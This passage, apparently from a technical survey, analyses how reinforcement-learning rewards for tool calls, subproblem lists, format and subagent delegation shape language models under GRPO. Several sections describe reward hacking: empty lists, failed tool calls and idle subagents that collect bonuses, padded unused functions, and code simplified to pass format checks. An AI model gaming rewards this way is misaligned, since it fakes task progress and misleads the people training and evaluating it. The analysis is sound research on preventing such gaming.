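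Their measurements give it some support. In the first 20 training steps, rollouts in which the reasoning role wrote nothing or only copied had consistently fewer turns than the others. Putting the division back into their finished method lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 47.9% on OlympiadBench, a large set of competition problems, and from 20.0% to 13.3% on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems out of 30. However, removing the division only reduced the laziness, and Kim and colleagues' vision model stopped making tool calls even after corrections for length.

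### Comparing different strategies in one group

Another line of work locates the trouble in GRPO's comparison itself. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine, and noticed that one group could contain rollouts with no searches, one search or several. They split each rollout's advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, into two parts:

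reward − group mean = (reward − mean for its strategy) + (mean for its strategy − group mean)

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four search once and three of them succeed, while the other four search twice and two of them succeed. The group's mean reward is 0.625. A correct rollout with two searches therefore gets an advantage of +0.375, and a wrong one gets −0.625. If two-search rollouts were compared only with each other, these advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, so each two-search rollout loses 0.125 by being compared with the whole group.

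Zhu and colleagues call the second part a bias. They report that ordinary GRPO failed to explore policies that search more than once, and that their method, which mostly compares rollouts with the same number of searches, raised average scores by up to 11.3 points.

Calling the second part "bias" is questionable, though, because averaged over many rollouts it is exactly the pressure derived at the start of this section. The policy learns from it which strategies succeed more often. Removing it protects strategies that look bad only because the model hasn't mastered them, as well as strategies that really are worse. The second part also accounts for only about 7% of the variance of the advantages in the example above, so less noise may not be the main benefit of removing it. Zhu and colleagues keep some of the information by blending their advantage with the ordinary one.

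In *ARC*, Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to customer-service agents, which can answer directly, ask for clarification, report progress or confirm before acting. They add an instruction naming one of these strategies to each training example, so all the rollouts in a group should follow the same strategy. After training, they remove the instructions and the model chooses the strategy itself.

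Their theory splits the variance of rewards into a part within strategies and a part between them. In a group of N rollouts the advantage has variance

(σ²_within + σ²_between)(1 − 1/N)

and the instruction removes σ²_between, provided that the model obeys it perfectly. Sampling more rollouts would not remove it.

The method raised the average score of a Qwen3-8B model trained with GRPO from 28.1 to 33.5 across ten benchmarks, with the largest gains on tasks that involve tool calls. The gain was little more than one point with two other algorithms. Tong and colleagues also left out the instruction in a random 20% of training cases, which made the groups more mixed, and the average on one set of tool-use tasks dropped from 47.0 to 35.0. This drop is better evidence for the grouping than the main comparison is, because the complete method also includes an entropy bonus.

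They set out to fix a bias in rewards that come partly from a model, which may prefer a certain style of reply and so give two equally good replies different scores. In mathematics, a program that checks the final answer doesn't score style, so a gap between strategies reflects how often each one currently succeeds. Telling the policy which strategy to use in each group would still help an intermediate output survive, because the policy would no longer choose whether to produce it and would keep practicing each strategy. Liang and colleagues' setup already does something similar by comparing lists of subproblems only with other lists. But this protects only the act of writing a list, since an empty list still competes with a useful one within the group.

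### Blame on tool calls

An outcome reward can also discourage a tool call that worked. If a model runs some code, gets the right result and then makes a mistake in the last line of its answer, the call gets the same negative advantage as the mistake.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines how this effect accumulates when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is trained on the DAPO-Math problems with multi-turn GRPO and a code interpreter. Accuracy on held-out problems rose at first and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The share of rollouts with a tool call stayed roughly level, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. Wrong rollouts also contained more calls than correct ones, partly because the model tended to retry after an error.

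In this version of GRPO, each rollout's reward counts once per turn in the group average. The paper proves that the advantages on all tool-call tokens then sum to a negative number exactly when wrong rollouts contain more such tokens per turn than correct ones. For example, a group might contain a correct rollout with two turns and 40 tool-call tokens, and a wrong rollout with four turns and 160 tool-call tokens. The advantage is +1.41 for the correct rollout and −0.71 for the wrong one. These advantages sum to zero over turns, but over tool-call tokens they sum to 40 × 1.41 − 160 × 0.71, or about −57. The sum can be negative even when most rollouts in a group are correct, because its sign depends on tokens per turn, not on the number of correct rollouts.

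The paper adds that averaging the loss over all tokens gives more weight to long rollouts, which are often wrong. In 73.6% of batches, the total credit for tool calls was negative under this weighting but positive when every rollout counted equally. Counting every rollout equally is a debatable standard, though, because it requires dividing by length, which Liu and colleagues identify as a bias.

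More fundamentally, a negative total advantage on tool calls does not show that training discourages them. Suppose a struggling model calls its tool in 90% of rollouts and has a 10% chance of success with or without the call. Tool calls receive most of the negative advantage because most rollouts contain one. But the average update to the logit for calling the tool is zero, because the rare rollouts without a call get the same negative advantage and each moves the logit nine times as far in the opposite direction. Tool use can therefore remain stable while the total is negative, as the experiment found.

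The decline in working calls needs a further explanation. One possibility is that the two pushes balance only over very many samples. Lowering the probability of correct code makes its alternatives more likely, and many of those are broken. The policy samples any particular broken version so rarely that the correction may come late.

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, has three parts:

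- Advantage Projection adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token for a problem, just enough to bring a negative average up to zero. In the example above it would add 0.28, giving about +1.70 in the correct rollout and −0.42 in the wrong one.
- Decision Contrast compares the average reward of rollouts with and without tools for the same problem. It adds the difference to the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer, with a smaller correction when either kind is scarce.
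- Supervised Replay stores tool calls from earlier correct rollouts and keeps training the model to reproduce them.

Decision Contrast measures the same difference as V_decompose − V_direct, but for calling a tool instead of decomposing. It would therefore speed up the loss of tool calls on problems where direct answers do better, and it is zero when a group contains no tool calls. Supervised Replay doesn't depend on what the policy currently samples, so it is the only one of the three that could restore a behaviour that has almost disappeared.

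With all three parts, the 1.5B model averaged 33.2% accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.6% for multi-turn GRPO. The 3B model averaged 43.5%, compared with 39.9%. Removing any one part lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by about three points. With all three parts, the 1.5B model also kept using its tool throughout training, while under ReTool it increasingly answered without the tool even as its training accuracy rose. The tests that remove one part at a time report only accuracy, so they don't show which part kept the model using its tool.

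## Requiring a number of intermediate outputs

A program can count subproblems or tool calls with almost no compute, so an obvious way to stop them from disappearing is to make the reward depend on the count. There are four main ways to do this. In the formulas below, r is the outcome reward, n is the number of intermediate outputs in a rollout, and u is 1 if n is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Design | Reward |
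|---|---|
| Hard minimum of m | r if n ≥ m, otherwise 0 |
| Bonus per output, or for any use | r + b·n, or r + b·u |
| Bonus up to a target rate H | r + α·max(H − rate, 0)·u |
| Cap at N | r + β·min(N − n, 0) |

Liang and colleagues require at least three subproblems, and a rollout with fewer gets a reward of 0 even if its answer is right. Writing the list therefore raises the expected reward whenever it leads to any correct answers. However, the rule also applies to problems that the model would solve better directly. It also can't restore the list once the model has stopped writing it, because if every rollout in a group falls short, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

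The other designs let the policy choose whether to produce the output, so their effect depends on the size of the bonus or penalty.

### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose rollouts with a tool call succeed at a rate V_use and direct answers at a rate V_direct. A flat bonus b for any use makes the tool call the better choice if

b > V_direct − V_use

Some designs pay the bonus only when the final answer is also correct. The condition then becomes

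b > V_direct / V_use − 1

With success rates of 50% and 52%, a flat bonus has to exceed 0.02 and a conditional one has to exceed 0.04. The difference is much larger when the model is bad at using the tool. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads images, with tools for enlarging part of an image and selecting video frames. Before any training, the model was right in 23.2% of the rollouts where it used a tool and 49.5% of those where it didn't. If the questions were equally hard in both cases, a flat bonus would have to exceed 0.26 and a conditional one would have to exceed 1.13, which is more than the reward for a correct answer.

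The best-known conditional bonus comes from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, who trained the same model to crop and enlarge parts of an image. Their reward is

R = R_acc + R_format + R_tool (the last term only if the answer is correct and the rollout contains at least one crop)

where R_acc is for the right answer and R_format penalises badly structured output. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, sets the bonus to 1. At the success rates above, that would fall just short. But Zheng and colleagues had filtered their fine-grained image questions, keeping those that the model could solve when it saw the right region. On such questions a crop is worth more, so a smaller bonus is enough.

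The experiment compared the conditional bonus with a flat bonus and no bonus. The scores are percent accuracy on V*, which asks about small details in large images, and on the two versions of HR-Bench, which uses images of up to 8K resolution.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text-only reasoning, no crops | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Crops allowed, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
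| Flat bonus | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Conditional bonus | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

The model soon stopped cropping without a bonus, kept cropping at a low, steady rate with a flat bonus, and gradually cropped more with the conditional bonus.

The model trained without a bonus, though, scored 53.4% on HR-Bench 4K, while a model that never had the tool scored 75.4%, slightly more than the full method. Losing the tool can't by itself explain a 22-point drop, so something else probably went wrong in that run, and the comparison makes the bonus look more valuable than it was. The results on 8K images are better evidence that cropping helps. The conditional bonus also beat the flat one by only 0.8 to 3 points, which could be chance if each figure comes from a single run.

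### Small bonuses under GRPO

The conditions above leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can greatly enlarge the effect of a small bonus. Suppose all four rollouts for a question are correct and one of them includes a crop, which earns a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1.73 for the rollout with the crop and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as in a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones. A bonus of 0.001 would produce the same advantages.

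On questions that the model already answers correctly with or without the tool, a conditional bonus is therefore the only difference in reward between rollouts, so the policy learns to call the tool where it needs it least. Tying the bonus to correct answers encourages unnecessary actions on these questions, although Zheng and colleagues write that it discourages them.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the DeepEyes bonus raised the tool-use ratio from about 20% to 100%, while accuracy hardly changed. The increase may have been so large partly because their training recipe discards groups in which all rewards are equal. With the bonus, a group of correct answers has unequal rewards if some rollouts crop and others don't, so it stays in the training data.

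### A bonus that switches off

Su and colleagues tried to avoid runaway use with a bonus that shrinks as the tool becomes more common. Their "curiosity" reward for a rollout is

r + α·max(H − rate, 0)·u + β·min(N − n, 0)

where the rate is the share of rollouts for the same question that use a visual tool. They set α to 0.5, H to 0.3, β to 0.05 and N to 1.

At a rate of 0.1, for example, each rollout that uses a tool earns a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1. At a rate of 0.3 or above, it earns nothing extra. Su and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per question, so the largest possible bonus is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875, when only one of the eight uses a tool. If two use a tool, each earns 0.025, and if three or more do, none earns a bonus. If no rollout uses a tool, none earns a bonus either, so this design also can't restore the use of a tool that has disappeared.

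While the tool still lowers accuracy, the bonus can hold its use at a steady level. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling and the sampling of only eight rollouts, the two pressures balance when the bonus equals the gap in success rates:

rate = H − (V_direct − V_use) / α

With a gap of 5 points, the rate settles at 0.3 − 0.05/0.5, or 20%. With a gap of 15 points or more, the bonus is too small to offset the gap at any rate, so use falls to zero.

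This roughly matches what Su and colleagues saw. The untuned model had a gap of about 26 points, and its rate fell from about 20% to zero, apparently with the bonus. They then gave the model a warm start by training it on examples of tool use, with supervision, before reinforcement learning. Without the bonus, the warm-started model's rate fell from about 55% to zero in 240 steps. With the bonus, the rate fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to about 80%.

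The bonus is zero above 30%, so tool use must have kept climbing for some other reason, most likely because it had begun to produce more correct answers. The final model scored 84.3% on V*, compared with 81.1% without the bonus, and averaged about 2.5 points higher across four benchmarks.

However, the switch-off does not reliably keep tool use near the target. When Kim and colleagues used the same formula and settings on questions about spatial relations, tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps. The formula gives no incentive to go far above 30%, and without a bonus the same model had almost stopped using the tool. GRPO's rescaling could explain the fast start, since in a group of eight wrong answers, a bonus of 0.0875 for one rollout gives it an advantage of +2.65. The bonus does not push the rate back down once it passes the target, but that doesn't explain why the ordinary pressure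 against using the tool didn't do so.

### Empty outputs earn the same bonus

The weakness of all these designs is that an empty output counts as much as a useful one. Suppose the reward adds 0.1 for any list of subproblems, and a model can answer directly, write a real list and follow it, or write an empty list and then answer directly.

| Behaviour | Success rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
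| Direct answer | 52% | 0.52 |
| Real list | 50% | 0.60 |
| Empty list | 52% | 0.62 |

If 40% of rollouts are direct, 40% have a real list and 20% have an empty one, the average reward is 0.572. The advantages, before any rescaling, are −0.052 for direct answers, +0.028 for real lists and +0.048 for empty ones, so at first training makes both kinds of list more common. But as direct answers disappear, the average rises above 0.60, and real lists become worse than average. In the end every rollout contains an empty list, and someone watching only the count would think the bonus had worked.

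Making the bonus larger doesn't help. With a bonus of 0.5, the real list gets a reward of 1.00 and the empty one 1.02, so the gap is still 0.02. Giving the bonus of 0.1 only for correct answers widens the gap slightly, to 0.022. Under a hard minimum, the real list gets 0.50 and the empty one 0.52. A bonus per item is even worse, since empty items are easier to add than real ones.

An empty list is a direct answer with extra text in front, so the two should succeed about equally often. In the long run, a count therefore preserves real lists only if they succeed more often than direct answers, and in that case the outcome reward already favours them. A count can still give the policy time to learn, because it keeps the policy producing the output while it is still bad at using it, as in the successful Pixel Reasoner run. Training may also end before the policy learns to produce empty lists.

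In one of Su and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to collect the tool-use bonus with failed calls. This model's warm start had shown only successful tool use, with no examples of recovering from a bad crop or frame. During reinforcement learning, its tool use rose at first, and so did the share of tool calls that failed. The model would make a call, receive an error message and answer from its text reasoning, collecting both the bonus for the call and the outcome reward for the answer. In one printed example of this kind of failure, the frame-selection tool returns an error and the model describes the scene anyway.

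This run also had the worst scores of the reinforcement-learning variants, averaging about 73 over the four benchmarks, compared with 75 for the run without a bonus and 77.5 for the full method. The no-bonus run had a better warm start, which may account for part of the gap between those two runs, but the result still suggests that a bonus the model has learned to game can be worse than no bonus.

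Models can also keep making useless tool calls after training. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and a third model, CodeV, with and without their tools. All three called a tool on more than 94% of questions, but the tools added at most 3 points of accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Pixel Reasoner gained 2.6 points on V* and lost 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K.

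More calls don't necessarily produce more varied evidence, either. Kim and colleagues' model made about three times as many crops per question with the DeepEyes bonus as without it, but the average overlap between crops was nearly the same (0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Zhao and colleagues note that some newer systems, including PyVision-RL and DeepEyesV2, use tools beyond cropping, such as code execution and search. An empty call is particularly easy to write in code, because a line that prints a constant would run without error and pass any check that only counted successful calls.

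### Caps and rewards for leaving the tool alone

A cap on calls limits compute and stops a policy from adding calls indefinitely to collect a per-call bonus. If each call adds 0.05 to the reward and lowers the success rate by one percentage point, the policy gains 0.04 per call, so without a cap it will keep adding calls until it reaches some other limit. A cap alone does not prevent collapse, because a rollout with no calls never incurs the penalty for exceeding it.

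Su and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.05 for every call after the first, so a rollout with three calls loses 0.10, more than the largest bonus. This penalty discourages the repeated cropping that their warm start teaches. In 70% of the warm start's image examples with tool use, the model crops more than once, to correct a crop that was in the wrong place or too large. With the penalty, a second crop is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points.

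Zhao and colleagues went further and rewarded their model for answering without the tool. A correct answer with no tool call earns extra reward only if two shares of the question's rollouts are high enough: the share that are correct, and the share that are correct and use no tool. This condition is meant to restrict the extra reward to questions that the model can already answer from the whole image.

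To keep the tool in use, they also selected the training questions. They gave the current model the correct close-up, and kept only questions where this raised its accuracy by a set amount. The two measures had very different effects:

| Training | Rollouts with a tool call | HR-Bench 8K | ZoomBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures | 88.8% | 77.3 | 56.8 |
| Selected questions only | 99.4% | 74.8 | 56.3 |
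| Extra reward only | below 1% | 71.5 | 48.2 |
| Neither | 98.3% | 71.9 | 55.5 |

With the extra reward but unselected questions, tool use fell below 1% by step 24. Choosing the questions was therefore what kept the model using the tool, since the condition on the extra reward was not enough. On HR-Bench 8K, a model that almost always called the tool and one that almost never did scored less than half a point apart. On ZoomBench, another test of fine visual detail, the model that used the tool scored 7 points higher. The tool-use rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the tool helps a model.

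### DecompRL and the size of a decomposition

The number of intermediate outputs matters most directly in a system that gets its variety from having many parts. One example is Decugis and colleagues' DecompRL, whose decompositions shrank during training. It allows at most six functions but sets no minimum.

It treats each function as a separate module. The copy of the model that writes the code I_i for a function sees the whole decomposition D but none of the code for the other functions:

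π(D, I_1, ..., I_n) = π(D) · π(I_1 | D) · ... · π(I_n | D)

This independence lets the system combine k versions of each of n functions into up to k^n complete programs. In training, it writes eight decompositions per problem and eight versions of each function, then tests a random sample of 512 combinations. A program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

This works well if each version is either right or wrong and a program passes exactly when all its parts are right. Decugis and colleagues checked 20 decompositions that had produced at least one passing program, and 17 fitted this pattern exactly.

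### The logmeanexp objective

Averaging the test results would favour decompositions that work reliably over ones that occasionally crack a hard problem. Taking the maximum has a different fault. With so many programs per problem, leaving out one decomposition would rarely change the maximum, so the policy would seldom learn which decompositions were better. Decugis and colleagues use a compromise called logmeanexp:

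β · log( (1/M) · Σ exp(r_j / β) )

where r_1 to r_M are the results for the M programs tested. A large β brings it close to the average, and a β near zero brings it close to the maximum. If a share p of the programs pass, the expression becomes β · log(p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p). For their Qwen 2.5 7B runs they chose β = 0.07. One passing program out of 512 then gives a score of about 0.56, half of them passing gives 0.95, and all of them gives 1. The plain averages are 0.002, 0.5 and 1.

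A decomposition's advantage is the score for all the programs written for a problem minus the score without that decomposition's programs. For example, a problem might have two decompositions, one with a single function and one with six, whose test results get equal weight. If the problem is easy, 20% of the single-function programs might pass and 12% of the six-function programs, because six functions give more chances for an error. The single-function decomposition then gets an advantage of 0.04 under plain averaging and 0.02 under logmeanexp. If the problem is hard, perhaps no single-function program passes and one in 512 of the six-function programs does. The six-function decomposition then gets an advantage of about 0.001 under averaging and 0.51 under logmeanexp.

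Logmeanexp still favours the smaller decomposition on the easy problem, so it doesn't reward size in itself. It shifts weight from easy problems, where one function may be best, to hard ones, where recombination may be the only way to find a solution. By this reasoning, a lower β should slow the shrinkage.

Decugis and colleagues contradict themselves on whether this happens. They write in their discussion of limitations that a lower β can delay the shrinkage, but in their analysis of the objective that a lower β makes decompositions shrink faster. They support the second statement with a plot of decomposition size during training, so it may describe the measurements, even though the first fits the theory better. Until someone resolves this contradiction, β isn't a dependable way to control the number of functions.

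### Why the size bonuses failed

Decugis and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of adding a reward bonus based on the size of the decomposition. They report that this led to reward hacking but don't describe what the model did.

A model would most likely respond to a size bonus by padding its decomposition with functions that do nothing or that no other function calls, since these make it larger without changing the solution. An example from a trained model, printed by Decugis and colleagues, shows how easily this happens. The task is to find the smallest number, no less than a given one, whose binary form is all ones. The model lists six functions, including one called "main" that it describes as a placeholder for any additional logic. In its sketch of the solution, the top-level function calls only two of the other five. Decugis and colleagues present this as a success, and it did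 lead to correct programs, but a size bonus would also reward the three unused functions.

The number of functions also falls because the model starts out less accurate when it decomposes problems. Before training, asking Qwen 2.5 7B to decompose lowered its pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, from 14% to 11%. Only 65% of the sample solutions in one of the training sets contain any functions, and Decugis and colleagues suspect that the data used to build such models is similar. They also point out that some of the decrease may be useful if the remaining functions are more relevant.

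### Results by token budget

The method's results depend heavily on how much text the model may generate per problem. The table gives the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved by versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The third column is for a model trained to maximise pass@8 instead of pass@1.

| Tokens per problem | GRPO | Trained for pass@8 | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
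| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

At 5,000 tokens DecompRL is far behind GRPO, because a single attempt with all its functions takes about 4,000 tokens, while a GRPO attempt takes about 545. DecompRL moves ahead between 10,000 and 50,000 tokens. At 500,000 it leads GRPO by 4 points and the pass@8 model by 2 points, or about six problems out of 279.

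A token budget also doesn't count the compute needed to run the programs. With 100,000 tokens, the GRPO model writes and tests about 180 programs per problem. DecompRL makes about 25 attempts and tests up to 4,096 combinations for each, or as many as 100,000 programs in all. Testing so many programs is worthwhile when each test takes little compute, as it does for short programs with short tests. This approach, and the large decompositions that make it possible, would be much less attractive where checking a solution is slow or expensive.

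### Paying for subagents in Kimi K2.5

In some newer systems, the intermediate output is a decision to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces Agent Swarm. In this system, an orchestrating model splits a task into parts and assigns them to subagents that work in parallel. During training, the orchestrator can fall back on doing everything itself, which Kimi's developers call "serial collapse".

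Their remedy adds two terms to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives it as

r = r_perf + λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish

The first term scores the result of the whole task, the second rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the third rewards it when they complete their subtasks.

The second term rewards parallel work, but an orchestrator can collect it by creating subagents that do nothing useful. If λ_1 · r_parallel is 0.1 in such a rollout, the orchestrator gains 0.1 as long as the idle subagents don't interfere with its work. The third term, the finishing reward, counters this by giving the orchestrator a reason to assign work that subagents can complete.

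An orchestrator could still earn both extra rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, since a subagent asked only to restate the question will complete its subtask every time. Moonshot limits how long this works by reducing the weights on both rewards to zero over the course of training. After that, delegation increases the reward only if it improves the result. Moonshot hasn't published the exact schedule.

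Even when the subtasks are real, the number of subagents doesn't determine how much time they save. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), on research agents that delegate in parallel, measures the length of a round of delegation by its slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10 steps, 1 step and 1 step, the round takes 10 steps instead of 12, a speedup of 1.2. If they take 4 steps each, the speedup is 3. A reward for creating subagents would be the same for both rounds.

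*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, found the same mismatch in practice. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents. *From Delegation to Coordination* trains on outcomes alone, with no reward for parallelism, and uses the speedup only to check whether the agents have learned to divide the work well.

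## Requiring a format

Many intermediate outputs can't be used until a program parses them. In Liang and colleagues' system, for example, a program extracts the subproblems from their tags, and a list that it can't parse gets a reward of 0. Some other designs give a negative reward instead.

Some format checks give partial credit and others don't. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward to train models to call tools. A response earns 1 if its reasoning and tool call are both in the right tags and the call matches the reference call, with the arguments in any order, and 0 otherwise. *Tool-R0* (2026) gives partial credit: 0.3 if the required tag is present, another 0.3 if a program can parse its contents, and 0.4 if the contents include at least one usable call.

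### Adding or multiplying

Let f be 1 if an output passes the format check and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be 1 if the output leads to the right result and 0 otherwise. A reward can add f and q, multiply them, or give credit for format only when the result is right.

| Output | f + q | f × q | q + f × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed and useful | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Well-formed but useless | 1 | 0 | 0 |
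| Malformed but useful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malformed and useless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Addition rewards well-formed output even when it is useless, and the other two designs don't. Those two are closely related, since the last column is q multiplied by 1 + f. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out more generally that when q can only be 0 or 1, multiplying it by a second score is the same as applying that score only to correct answers.

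Adding a format reward to the accuracy reward is a bigger problem under GRPO, as are small bonuses for tool use. If four rollouts are all wrong and only one is well-formed, training reinforces that one as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. Verma writes that people in online forums often complain about the result, in which the format reward reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero.

In theory, an additive format reward should do lasting harm only if following the format competes with getting the right answer. Once all rollouts are well-formed, they earn the same extra point, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

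In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), the format reward competes with the reward for correct answers. The model receives the format reward when its code runs, and simple code runs more reliably than code that tackles the whole problem. With half of the total weight on format, the model favoured simple code, which the paper attributes to reward hacking, and reached 48.5% accuracy, less than with a smaller format weight. With no format reward, it reached only 41.7%, because too few of its early attempts received any reward.

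*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a medical search agent. With addition, the format score rose steadily while correctness fluctuated without improving. When the agent earned the format score only for correct answers, both improved. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares addition and multiplication with a different second reward, which measures how closely the output resembles human work. The choice made little difference on bug fixing but mattered a lot on a number puzzle where the model could trick the program that checked its answers, because the tricks still earned a reward under addition.

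### Why lowering the format weight may not be enough

GRPO can also give a rollout the same advantage whether it satisfies one reward or both. In a group of two rollouts, total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do total rewards of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward separately before adding them, so totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2.

They tested this on tool calling with the additive reward from *ToolRL* (2025), which scores format as 0 or 1 and correctness from −3 to 3. Compared with GRPO, their method raised average accuracy over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 30.2% to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. However, Verma lists it among the ideas that failed.

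Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distinguishes a total reward of 1 from a total of 2, but it left the model with 0% correct formatting and 29.3% accuracy. A model therefore doesn't always learn to earn the easier reward. Here the format reward may have been too small compared with the correctness reward, which had a range of six points.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried lowering the weight of an easy reward, given for keeping a mathematical solution under 4,000 tokens. Halving the weight barely changed how often a 7B model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers prioritized correctness and had a much larger effect. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of responses over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

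Multiplication also has a weakness: it gives the model little to learn from early in training, when few rollouts are both well-formed and correct. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct formatted 4.7% of its responses correctly and had an accuracy of 17.9%. If formatting and accuracy were independent, only about 3% of groups of four would contain a rollout that was both well-formed and correct, while about 18% would contain a well-formed one. Addition gives the model something to learn from in many more groups. *Tool-R0* gives the same reason for its partial credit.

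*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple additive format rewards often worked best for mathematical reasoning. This fits the argument about competition, since putting an answer in a box hardly interferes with finding it. Stricter rules did worse, and one caused training to collapse early. That rule allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish.

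### A format reward that discouraged tool use

A separate format reward can suppress the intermediate output whose format it is meant to protect. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames from selected parts. When the format reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model quickly stopped requesting frames. A direct answer, even a guess, reliably earned the format reward, while every request risked a formatting error.

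Suppose 10% of rollouts with a request contain a malformed one and receive no reward, and the rest succeed half the time. With a format reward of 1, the errors lower the average reward by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15 per rollout. Without it, they lower the average by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. He et al. removed the format reward. Their system already ended a rollout at the first malformed action, so an error still ruled out any reward for the answer. This works like multiplying the answer reward by zero when the format is wrong, and it gives no extra reward for avoiding the tool.

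### When the reasoning has to follow a format

Liang and colleagues also tried a format rule on the conquering stage, where the model solves the subproblems and then the original problem. For a list of n subproblems, a solution earned a positive reward only if it contained the labels "subproblem 1" to "subproblem n − 1" and the right final answer. Otherwise, it earned a negative reward. The scores are percentages averaged over the four competition sets.

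| Training | Solutions in the required format | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 40.7 | 72.2 |
| Without the rule | 42.6 | 51.3 | 81.6 |
| With the rule | 92.1 | 45.2 | 77.3 |

The rule produced the required format, but it reduced the improvement in pass@1 by more than half. The model trained without the rule scored higher on all four test sets, with gaps ranging from 4.1 points on HMMT to 10.1 on AIME 2024, so one unusual exam doesn't explain the difference.

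Liang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by training a model to follow instructions more strictly, but the term doesn't explain the loss. One likely cause is that the rule penalises correct solutions that don't use the format. If correct solutions initially used the format as often as others did, the rule turned about 28% of them into failures. The rule also uses up tokens by making the model go through every subproblem, even when the list is poor or the model has already found the answer. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

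### Why a handover is different

A format rule on the list of subproblems doesn't have this drawback. If the program can't extract the list, the next stage receives nothing, however good the ideas in the list are. The payoff table's row for malformed but useful output is therefore empty, and multiplying by f doesn't penalize any list that could have helped.

In the conquering stage, that row contains many correct solutions. The model can use a substitution or an intermediate result without a label, because it reads its own reasoning as it writes. A program has to extract only the final answer, and the box is enough to locate it.

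Tool calls are handovers too. *MCP Bridge* (2025) trained two Qwen3 models to produce calls in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It compared a reward for choosing the right tool, a reward for formatting the call so that it could be parsed, and both together. Rewarding only the choice of tool brought limited gains, with scores of 61.3% for the 4B model and 68.6% for the 8B. Rewarding only the format worked nearly as well as using both rewards. The models could probably already choose the right tool in many cases and mainly needed to learn how to write the call.

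A handover format can be stricter than necessary. *Tool-R0* uses a lenient parser and converts whatever it finds into a standard form, so fewer usable calls fail the format check.

### When tool calls become malformed

A policy can also lose a format that it had at the start of training. Hao, Jin and colleagues studied this in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026). They used BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model makes a series of tool calls over several turns of conversation. Its four settings are basic, missing functions, missing parameters and very long contexts. They trained on 300 tasks from the first three settings and tested on the remaining tasks. A rollout received a reward of 1 if both the final state of the simulated system and the path of calls passed the benchmark's checks, and 0 otherwise.

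The trouble came from control tokens, which mark structure instead of carrying content. One opens a tool call, for example, and another ends the model's turn. Hao and colleagues sorted outputs into four states:

- In a healthy tool call, the opening and closing tags match and the content between them is valid.
- A healthy response is ordinary text with no tool tags, followed by the end-of-turn marker.
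- Polluted text mixes the two, for example by opening a tool call in the middle of a sentence and never closing it.
- A collapsed output contains little or nothing except control tokens, such as a marker that opens a tool call followed at once by one that ends the turn.

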